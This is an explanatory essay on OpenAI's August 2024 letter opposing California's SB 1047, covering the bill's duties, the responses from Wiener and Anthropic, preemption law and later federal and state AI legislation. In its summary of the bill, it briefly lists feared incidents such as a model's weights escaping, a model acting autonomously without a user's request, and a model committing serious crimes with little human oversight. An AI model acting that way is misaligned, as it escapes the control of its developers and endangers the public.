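# OpenAI's August 2024 letter opposing California's SB 1047

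## What would SB 1047 have required, and how far had it got by August 2024?

On August 21, 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to California State Senator Scott Wiener to oppose Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, which would place safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Kwon wanted the federal government, rather than a state, to write such rules. The letter drew attention because OpenAI had previously called for AI regulation. Two former employees pointed this out in a letter to the governor later that month.

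The bill's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The bill dealt with a short list of catastrophes that a very powerful model might make possible, and left everyday problems, such as biased hiring software or deepfakes, to other laws.

Wiener and the legislature rewrote the bill often. On the day of the letter, the current version was from August 19, and the Assembly amended it again on August 22, according to the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) sets the August 22 version beside the final one. The definitions of a covered model and of critical harm are the same in both, and the official summary of the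 duties hardly changed. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), is therefore a good guide to the bill that Kwon opposed, though some details of its wording may date from a few days after his letter.

### Which models, and which harms

SB 1047 would have applied to companies that made a "covered model". Until January 1, 2027, that would have meant a model whose training both took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (roughly, single additions and multiplications) and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. The smallest system the bill counted as a computing cluster, which could perform 10^20 operations a second, would need about eleven and a half days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog described the bill's targets as systems that "haven't been invented yet".

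A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the finished model further on additional data, would have become a developer in its own right if the work took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have reset the computing thresholds every year. The dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation, so the agency could not have extended the law to cheap models. The definition of a developer did not depend on where the company had its offices.

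"Critical harm" meant any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative of one caused or "materially enabled" it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
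- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill put no number on "mass casualties", and the fourth item was open-ended. But the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from dangerous software that included the model if the model had contributed nothing material to it.

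### What a developer would have had to do

Before training began, a developer would have had to put cybersecurity protections in place against theft and misuse of the model, including by well-funded, patient attackers known as advanced persistent threats. It would also have needed the ability to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under its control. A company that published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would not have had to shut down copies that others had downloaded, because those were outside its control.

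The central document was the safety and security protocol, a written plan for preventing critical harm. It had to describe the developer's protections, give a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, explain how the tests accounted for changes other people might make to the model later, and state the conditions for a full shutdown. Its requirements had to be specific enough for a third party to check whether the company had followed them. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a copy. The company could redact the copy only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the attorney general could ask for the full version.

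Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and, as far as reasonably possible, to make sure that the model's actions could be traced back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The same rules applied to a company that used a model only in-house, if the use went beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance.

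Most of this rested on "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin explained it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. To judge whether a developer had met it, a court would have considered the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive. A company that matched industry practice would have had a respectable defence, while one that lagged behind would have given the attorney general an argument against it.

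After release the paperwork continued:

- Within 30 days of first releasing the model or putting it to use, and every year after that, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general. The statement had to include an assessment of how the protocol might prove insufficient.
- From January 1, 2026, the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor the unredacted documents and publish a redacted report.
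- It had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Incidents included theft or escape of the weights, critical failure of the controls, and a model acting autonomously without a user's request, in each case only if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

SB 1047 would have placed lighter duties on operators of large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, determine whether it intended to train one, and be able to shut down that customer's resources.

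The bill would also have required developers to consider guidance from the federal government's AI Safety Institute and its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The bill's duties would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, and the whole chapter would not have applied to the extent that federal law preempted, or displaced, it.

### Enforcement, the board, whistleblowers and CalCompute

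The attorney general could sue developers that violated the bill. A developer faced a civil penalty only if its violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety, and only for events from January 1, 2026 onward. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders. A company whose only violation was failing to publish its protocol could therefore have faced an injunction but not a fine.

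A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have sat inside the Government Operations Agency. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in CBRN weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would have chosen the remaining two members. No member could have held a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. The board would have approved or blocked the agency's thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance before they took effect, but it would not have licensed models or approved their release.

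The whistleblower provisions were broader than the rest of the bill. A developer could not stop employees from going to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the model was not a covered model and the company was breaking no law. "Employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who used it a monthly update on the investigation.

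CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, was the only part of the bill that offered something to the industry's smaller players. SB 1047 would have required only a framework for the cluster, not its construction. If the legislature provided the money, a 14-member consortium would have drawn up the framework, with the University of California as the preferred host for the cluster, and reported to the legislature by January 1, 2026.

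### An example: a $150 million model and a $2 million fine-tune

A developer that spent $150 million on computing power for a training run of more than 10^26 operations would have had to meet every requirement described above, from the protocol to the yearly audit. If it broke the rules and somebody got hurt, the penalty could have reached $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. Damages would have been added to the penalty, and the bill did not cap them.

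A start-up then spends $2 million fine-tuning this model, say for legal work. That is below the $10 million threshold, so the start-up is not a "developer". It does not have to produce a protocol, audit, statement or incident report, although ordinary law still applies to it.

If somebody used the start-up's version to mount a catastrophic cyberattack, the first company could still have been responsible. It would have had to account for later modifications, including fine-tuning, in its testing procedure and take reasonable care that its model would not materially enable such an attack. It would not have been liable for everything that happened downstream, however. According to Calvin, a developer would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

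Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned "derivatives" covered only those that cost more than $10 million, so the start-up's version was neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. A court might have treated this as a drafting error. In most cases it would have made little difference, because the first company still owed reasonable care for the original model.

### From February to August 21

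In September 2023, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 294, an "intent bill" that could not yet move through the legislature and served to draw comments. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* described a plan that already included testing for safety risks, liability, CalCompute and identity checks on cloud customers. He introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024.

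SB 1047 passed three Senate committees with no votes against, and on May 21 the full Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1, with seven members absent, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection passed it 8 to 0 in June. The committee's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), opened with a quotation from current and former employees of frontier AI companies warning about the technology's risks. The bill then met more opposition, passing the judiciary committee 9 to 1 on July 2 and the appropriations committee 11 to 3 on August 15.

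The appropriations committee passed the bill with a large set of amendments, which Calvin summarised.

| Before the August amendments | After them |
|---|---|
| A new Frontier Model Division receives company documents and issues guidance | No division; the attorney general receives the documents, and the Government Operations Agency issues the rules |
| Five-member board | Nine-member board |
| Certificate of compliance, with a penalty for perjury | Statement of compliance, under existing law on false filings |
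| "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" |
| Penalties possible without harm or imminent risk | Penalties only for harm or imminent risk |
| Developer specifies its tests before training | Developer records its tests before release |
| No permanent dollar threshold for fine-tuning | $10 million threshold, which no agency can change |
| Uniform price schedules for developers and cloud providers | Requirement dropped |

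Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and had a strong incentive to present the changes as generous to industry. But his account of the main changes matches the final text, and Consumer Watchdog, citing press reports, also found that the amendments had loosened liability. It added that a number of them came from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. The amendments matter for reading Kwon's letter because, by August 21, a complaint about perjury or the Frontier Model Division would have applied only to an earlier version of the bill.

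The amended text was printed on August 19, and the next day the Assembly sent it to third reading, the stage at which the full Assembly votes. When Kwon wrote the letter, SB 1047 still needed that vote, the Senate's agreement to the Assembly's changes, and the governor's signature.

The bill's sponsors were Calvin's organisation, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, also backed it, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener noted in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The AI researchers Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna.

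## What did OpenAI's letter say, and did it criticise any part of the bill?

Kwon signed the letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to Wiener on August 21, and its subject line ends with "OPPOSE". Kwon copied in Governor Gavin Newsom, state Senate leader Mike McGuire, and the members of the Assembly. OpenAI also emailed the letter to at least one news outlet, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

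Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement with OpenAI, but did not say what the company had asked for in those talks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reports, citing state filings, that OpenAI and other technology companies had lobbyists working on the bill.

### Kwon's argument, in order

Kwon wrote that SB 1047 had "inspired thoughtful debate" and that OpenAI supported "the intent behind some of its provisions", above all the aim of ensuring that companies develop and deploy frontier AI safely. He opposed the bill, however, arguing that frontier AI matters so much to national security and American competitiveness that it should be under federal regulation rather than a "patchwork" of state laws (the opponents' term for differing state laws that a company must follow at the same time).

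The rest of the letter has four parts:

- On national security, Kwon argued that federal agencies have the expertise to manage CBRN risks, that states would compete with them for scarce specialists, and that a federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China.
- On the technological lead of California and the country, he warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state.
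- On existing federal work, he pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and to three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed.
- On the future, he accepted that states could pass narrower laws on subjects such as biased hiring and deepfakes, and help to build data centres and power plants.

Kwon did not discuss most of SB 1047, including the $100 million threshold, the tests before release, the shutdown capability, the yearly audits, the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the whistleblower rules and the size of the penalties. He proposed no change to the text. He also did not mention the previous week's amendments, although he was probably working from the amended bill, since he named the Board of Frontier Models and not the Frontier Model Division, which the amendments had abolished.

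### Wiener's reply, and whether he was right

Wiener answered the same day in a press release from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He opened by claiming that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill," then replied in turn to its arguments about Congress, national security and departures from California.

The letter criticised specific parts of the bill. In the section on national security, Kwon objected that the bill dealt with CBRN and other critical harms through safety and security protocols, gave enforcement to state bodies such as the attorney general's office, and created the Board of Frontier Models.

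His complaint, however, was about who would be in charge. He wrote that federal agencies were better placed to handle the subject, and did not call the protocols too detailed or the attorney general's powers too wide. His wording also suggests that the Board would have shared in enforcement, but the California Legislature's text gives enforcement to the attorney general and no part of it to the Board.

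One way to test Wiener's claim is to imagine that Congress had passed the same text, with a federal department in the attorney general's place. Kwon's objections about security and a patchwork of state laws would disappear. His warning about innovation could still apply, because a law can slow a company down whoever enforces it. But Kwon did not connect the slowdown to any duty in the bill, and in the next sentence he called for federal policy "rather than state ones". ThePrint reported that OpenAI said the bill created an uncertain legal environment. The closest the letter comes to this is a line about the "clarity and certainty" that federal policies could provide, and Kwon did not identify an unclear clause in the bill.

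However, Kwon also wrote that OpenAI shared the concerns of Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and cited her August 7 letter to Wiener. Wiener did not mention this. In her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren criticised particular provisions at length. She objected that the bill relied on technical guidance that did not exist yet. She also thought that liability for other people's misuse would stop companies from releasing open models, and that "kill switches" would deter entrepreneurs, since nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off. If OpenAI shared all of these concerns, it had indirectly criticised the bill's substance.

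I would not put much weight on this.

Kwon cited Lofgren in the part about California's economy, quoting two passages about innovation and about companies incorporating elsewhere or withholding models. Her letter predates the August amendments, as does the other congressional letter he cited, from August 15. The members of Congress who sent the August 15 letter wrote again on August 19, in a letter also published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). They acknowledged that the bill had changed substantially but said they still saw serious problems with it. So Kwon was right that they remained opposed, but he relied on their authority more than on their detailed objections.

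### Did OpenAI accept the bill's core duties?

Wiener also wrote that OpenAI "appears to acknowledge" that two of the bill's core provisions were "reasonable and implementable". They required companies to test very powerful models for foreseeable risks before release and to be able to shut down models in their possession. He added that OpenAI had repeatedly committed to doing the testing.

The word "implementable" is well founded for the testing, because OpenAI reported that it already ran such tests. It had a Preparedness Framework, its own policy for checking whether new models are dangerously capable, and Kwon wrote that the government's voluntary commitments had reinforced OpenAI's existing practices.

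"Reasonable" is weaker, because a company can choose to run a test and still not want a state official to judge in court whether it tested carefully enough. Anthropic took this position in July 2024, when it described its own safety policy as a reasonable burden but opposed the bill as then written because the state could have enforced the contents of such policies.

On the shutdown capability, Wiener could rely only on Kwon's silence, and the only comment on shutdown connected with the letter is Lofgren's criticism of it. That silence is weak evidence of agreement, because OpenAI could object to who should regulate without accepting what the bill required. Wiener's short list of core provisions also left out audits, incident reports, liability and whistleblowers, and the letter doesn't indicate OpenAI's view on any of them.

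### Anthropic's letters

On July 23, four weeks before Kwon wrote, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, Hank Dempsey, sent a letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee. Anthropic (2024) took the formal position "support if amended". It did not support the bill as written, but promised to if the legislature made all of its proposed changes.

Anthropic's main objection was to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue a company for large penalties before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so regulators might force companies to do the wrong things. As evidence, it said its leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy still uncovered many ambiguities.

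Anthropic instead proposed that each developer of a model costing more than $100 million be required to publish a safety and security protocol, but be free to decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state's role would mostly be to check that the company had published the protocol and was not misrepresenting how it followed it. If a catastrophe happened and a weak protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share the liability even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted this with a terrorist using a laptop to plan an attack. The laptop's maker cannot prevent that, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought the developer had a duty to try.

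The letter then listed changes clause by clause. The table compares the main ones with the final bill and with Calvin's account of the August amendments.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Drop the uniform pricing rules | Adopted |
| Drop the references to perjury | Adopted |
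| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Allow enforcement before harm only for protocol failures, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Fines require harm or imminent risk, but the attorney general can seek an injunction over any violation |
| Count fine-tuning as a new model only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, without the 10 percent rule |
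| Drop the identity checks on cloud customers | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports | Not adopted; still 72 hours |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Not adopted |
| Remove the open-ended category of critical harm | Not adopted |

Anthropic was not responsible for every change in the right-hand column. Calvin, for example, attributed the end of the pricing rules to feedback from start-ups and larger companies. But Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

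On August 21, the day of Kwon's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) called the new bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Amodei wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. He thought the burden on companies like his was manageable. He most liked that every large developer would have to adopt a protocol and be honest with the public about it.

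Amodei still worried about the requirement that auditors check compliance with the whole bill, including its "reasonable care" language, under binding rules from a state agency. As he understood it, this would not lead to unnecessary enforcement before any harm, but he found the wording ambiguous and warned that poor implementation could draw the audits away from the bill's core safety aspects. He also saw a risk of overreach in the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. He set out its pros and cons to inform the governor's decision, which was less than the support Anthropic had promised for a fully amended bill.

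Anthropic came to view SB 1047 less favourably. When it endorsed Wiener's later bill, SB 53, in September 2025, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the earlier attempt.

### What legislators could do with each letter

Anthropic, which ended up mildly in favour of SB 1047, criticised far more of it than OpenAI did. In its July letter, Anthropic gave the committee specific sections to delete, replacement numbers and conditions for its support. Members could accept some requests and refuse others, and they did. This had drawbacks for the bill's supporters, because the legislature gave up some of the state's power to act before a disaster and did not get a full endorsement in return.

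The two former OpenAI employees contrasted OpenAI's response with Anthropic's in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), addressed to Newsom and the legislature's leaders and dated August 22. They disagreed with some of the changes that Anthropic had requested, but credited it with raising specific concerns, asking for amendments and then reassessing the bill. They wrote that OpenAI's complaints were "not constructive" and did not seem to be in good faith.

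The first charge is accurate, because no redrafting could have met Kwon's objection. If legislators had removed the Board, the attorney general would still have enforced the bill, and if they had removed the attorney general's role too, little of a state safety law would have been left. They could only drop the bill or limit themselves to the narrower subjects that Kwon was willing to leave to the states. But this does not show bad faith. Someone who sincerely believes that a state should not regulate frontier models has no amendment to offer, and asking for one would weaken the argument.

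The timing also left little room for bargaining. Anthropic had written before the appropriations committee amended the bill, but Kwon wrote six days after, and the legislature's session ended on August 31 (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). By the time he wrote, a letter of outright opposition was useful mainly for persuading the people he had copied in: the Assembly, which could still vote the bill down, and the governor, who could veto it.

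## Should Congress or the states write the rules for frontier AI?

Kwon objected to SB 1047 mainly because it was a state law. He spread his reasons over several parts of OpenAI's letter, but they fit together into one argument:

1. If states regulate frontier models, their laws will differ, and companies will have to follow all of them at once.
2. Following many different laws slows innovation.
3. One set of federal policies would give companies certainty, protect the public and help the United States to lead the writing of global standards.
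4. AI is a change on the scale of the telephone or the internet, and the federal government is the main regulator of both.
5. The federal government should therefore regulate frontier models, and California should not enact SB 1047.

A legislator could prefer one federal law to fifty state laws and still vote for SB 1047 as a stopgap. To persuade that legislator, Kwon needed to show that Congress was about to act, or that a few years without binding rules would be better than a few years under California's, but he did neither.

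The patchwork was also only a prediction in August 2024, because no state had a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. States did have differing laws that covered AI in employment. Colorado had passed a broad law on high-stakes automated decisions in May, and Illinois had passed one on AI in hiring and other employment decisions in August. But Kwon was content to leave bias in hiring to the states, so his argument must depend on something particular to frontier models.

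Apart from national security, the best argument for federal rules is that a company trains a model once and offers it everywhere. An employer can follow Colorado's hiring rules in Denver and Illinois's in Chicago, but a developer cannot afford to train a separate model for each state. The strictest state could therefore in effect set the rules for the whole country.

Kwon offered less support for his point about global standards. The European Union's AI Act, which includes duties for developers of general-purpose models, had entered into force three weeks before his letter, so OpenAI would face foreign rules whatever California did. A federal law might have given American diplomats an alternative to promote abroad, and a California law would have been less useful for that.

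### Who regulates the telephone and the internet?

Kwon wrote in the letter that the telephone and the internet are "primarily regulated by the federal government". This is more accurate for the telephone today than it was in the past. Wisconsin put telephone companies under a state commission in 1907, New York did so in 1910, and California followed soon afterwards. Congress did not create the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) until 1934, and it gave the FCC authority over interstate and foreign calls but left calls within a state to that state.

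For most of the twentieth century, a state commission set the price of Californians' local calls. The Supreme Court enforced the division between federal and state authority over telephone service in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), when it refused to let the FCC impose its accounting rules on the states' regulation of local service.

Congress later gave the federal government more power over telephone service. In 1993 it barred states from regulating mobile phone companies' rates, and in 1996 it opened local service to competition under federal rules. But it let states keep protecting telephone customers in other ways.

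The internet fits Kwon's description less well. The United States has no general federal law on consumer privacy. California passed a privacy law in 2018 that gives residents the right to see the data companies hold about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. By the time of Kwon's letter, nearly twenty other states had passed privacy laws.

California also passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, after the FCC repealed a similar federal rule. The law requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Industry groups sued, and in 2022 a federal appeals court let the law stand. The court reasoned that the FCC had given up its power to impose such rules, so the agency could not stop a state from imposing them.

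This history supports a weaker claim than Kwon's. Technologies of national importance tend to acquire strong federal rules, but states often regulate them first and keep some of that authority afterwards. Congress also established the federal role in telephone service by passing statutes, and it had passed no such statute for frontier AI.

In one respect, though, Kwon's case is stronger than the telephone comparison suggests. Lawmakers could divide calls into local and interstate ones, but they cannot do the same with a model that a company trains in Texas, runs from a data centre in Iowa and offers to users in Sacramento. Any state law about how developers build such a model will affect people and companies elsewhere.

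### A stopgap until Congress acts

Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the problem, but said it had not done so and he doubted it would. He added that, by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law, and Californians would have gone without that protection while they waited for Congress.

California's privacy law supports Wiener's point about delay, because Congress still had not passed a general privacy law six years after California acted. It also partly supports Kwon, because the state privacy laws that followed differ, for example in which companies they cover and how the states enforce them. Companies have found ways to handle these differences. Microsoft, for instance, extended the main rights in California's law to its customers throughout the United States. That saved it from running separate systems, but it also meant that California had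 set a national policy, which was part of what Kwon feared.

Saunders and Kokotajlo replied differently in their letter to Newsom, writing that they saw no sign Congress would pass meaningful AI regulation, and that if it did, the federal law could preempt California's. On this view, California risked little by going first.

They were right about the law, but a state statute can make a federal one harder to pass. In 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, objected that it would not guarantee Californians the same protections as their state's law, and the bill never reached the floor. Two years later Pelosi opposed SB 1047. Kwon could have argued that SB 1047 would create a similar obstacle to a national AI law, but he did not.

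### When federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Courts recognise several ways in which a federal statute can displace a state one:

- Congress can write the displacement into the statute. Lawyers call this express preemption.
- Congress can regulate a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude it left no room for the states. Nuclear safety is the usual example. In 1983 the Supreme Court accepted that federal law occupies that field, though it let California block new nuclear plants on economic grounds.
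- If a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, the state law gives way even though Congress never mentioned it.

Congress also decides how much state law to displace. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states can require employers to pay more, but a state cannot require a nutrition label that differs from the federal one. This difference is very important to OpenAI because a federal AI law that set only a floor would leave every state free to add requirements, and the patchwork of state laws could continue.

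Federal agencies can displace state law only within the powers Congress has given them, and a president cannot do it by order without a statute. In August 2024, no federal statute set safety duties for developers of frontier models, so SB 1047 could not conflict with one.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly burden that commerce even when Congress has not acted. Courts almost always strike down state laws that favour local companies over outsiders. They normally uphold laws that treat both alike, unless the burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to the local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

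The Supreme Court showed how hard that second kind of challenge is to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Californians eat a lot of pork but produce little of it, so farms in other states paid nearly all the cost of compliance. The Court still rejected the producers' challenge and refused to hold that a state law is invalid merely because it has large effects outside the state.

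SB 1047 would have been in a similar position. It applied to developers wherever they had their offices, so it did not favour Californian companies. A developer suing to block it would have had difficulty showing that the costs of testing, auditing and reporting clearly outweighed the benefit of preventing mass casualties. California's case would have been weaker against a company that neither trained its model in the state nor offered it there, because the local benefit would have been harder to identify. No court considered these questions, because Newsom vetoed the bill.

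### What Congress has done since the letter

Kwon wrote that lawmakers had presented "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models" and gave three examples that OpenAI had endorsed. His own descriptions of them show that this was the wrong label:

- The Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The institute's standards and tests would have been voluntary.
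- The CREATE AI Act would have set up a shared national pool of computing power and data for researchers.
- The NSF AI Education Act would have paid for training and scholarships through the National Science Foundation.

None of the three bills in Congress would have required OpenAI to test a model, publish a safety plan or report an accident, so passing them would have left open the gap that SB 1047 was meant to fill.

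Congress passed none of the three bills. The Senate's commerce committee approved them on July 31, 2024, but the full Senate did not vote on them, and they lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Members later revived the Future of AI Innovation Act, which had still not become law in June 2026, when two House members put its text into a larger draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

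Congress put more effort into stopping the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Supporters of preemption then tried to add it to the annual defence bill, but failed again.

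Unlike the national framework Kwon had called for, the moratorium would have ended the patchwork of state rules without putting any federal safety rules in their place. The Senate's vote therefore shows how little support there was for preemption on its own, but it does not show that Congress rejected a national framework, because none had been offered.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws, such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy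 Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

EPIC is right about the order itself, since a lawsuit must rest on a federal statute or the Constitution. But the administration could still influence states without winning in court. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado's governor had expressed doubts about the law since signing it.

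The pressure on Utah was more direct. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

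On June 4, 2026, almost two years after Kwon's letter, Congress got a serious proposal of the kind he had asked for. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined binding duties for the largest developers with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use AI.

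Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer groups almost universally rejected the bill. A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states also signed a letter against the freeze.

The sponsors then split up the package. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that in July the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of it, and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23.

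The FRONTIER Act uses SB 1047's computing threshold, 10^26 operations, and adds duties as companies grow, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

- Every company that has trained such a model must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when it releases it, and must report serious safety incidents.
- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and undergo an outside audit every year.
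- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order could cost a company $10 million a day. In this respect the bill is tougher than SB 1047, under which the attorney general would have had to ask a court to intervene.

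Supporters of the FRONTIER Act made the same case for uniformity as Kwon. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The clause appears to cover existing laws too, since the summary from Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. Laws protecting minors, rules for people who use AI, and laws that apply to everyone would remain.

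Trahan has since changed her position on preemption. On November 19 she released an outline that changes the clause to set a federal minimum, so that more protective state laws would stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

By early December 2026, neither chamber had voted on the FRONTIER Act, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress in November's elections, so Trahan's version has better prospects than the original. It would still need the signature of a president whose administration wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, or enough votes to override his veto.

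Wiener's doubts about Congress have held up for more than two years. If Congress passes a law in 2027, it may well set a federal floor, which would give OpenAI national rules without ending state ones. That floor would also be hard to apply. For example, a state might require faster incident reports but no audits, and someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall.

### Has a patchwork formed?

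Three states now have laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, in September 2025, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois followed with SB 315.

| Law | What it requires |
|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Whistleblowers have protection. |
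| RAISE Act (New York), in force from January 2027 | Large developers publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours and register with a new state office. |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Duties closely related to those in the other two laws, probably including outside audits. |

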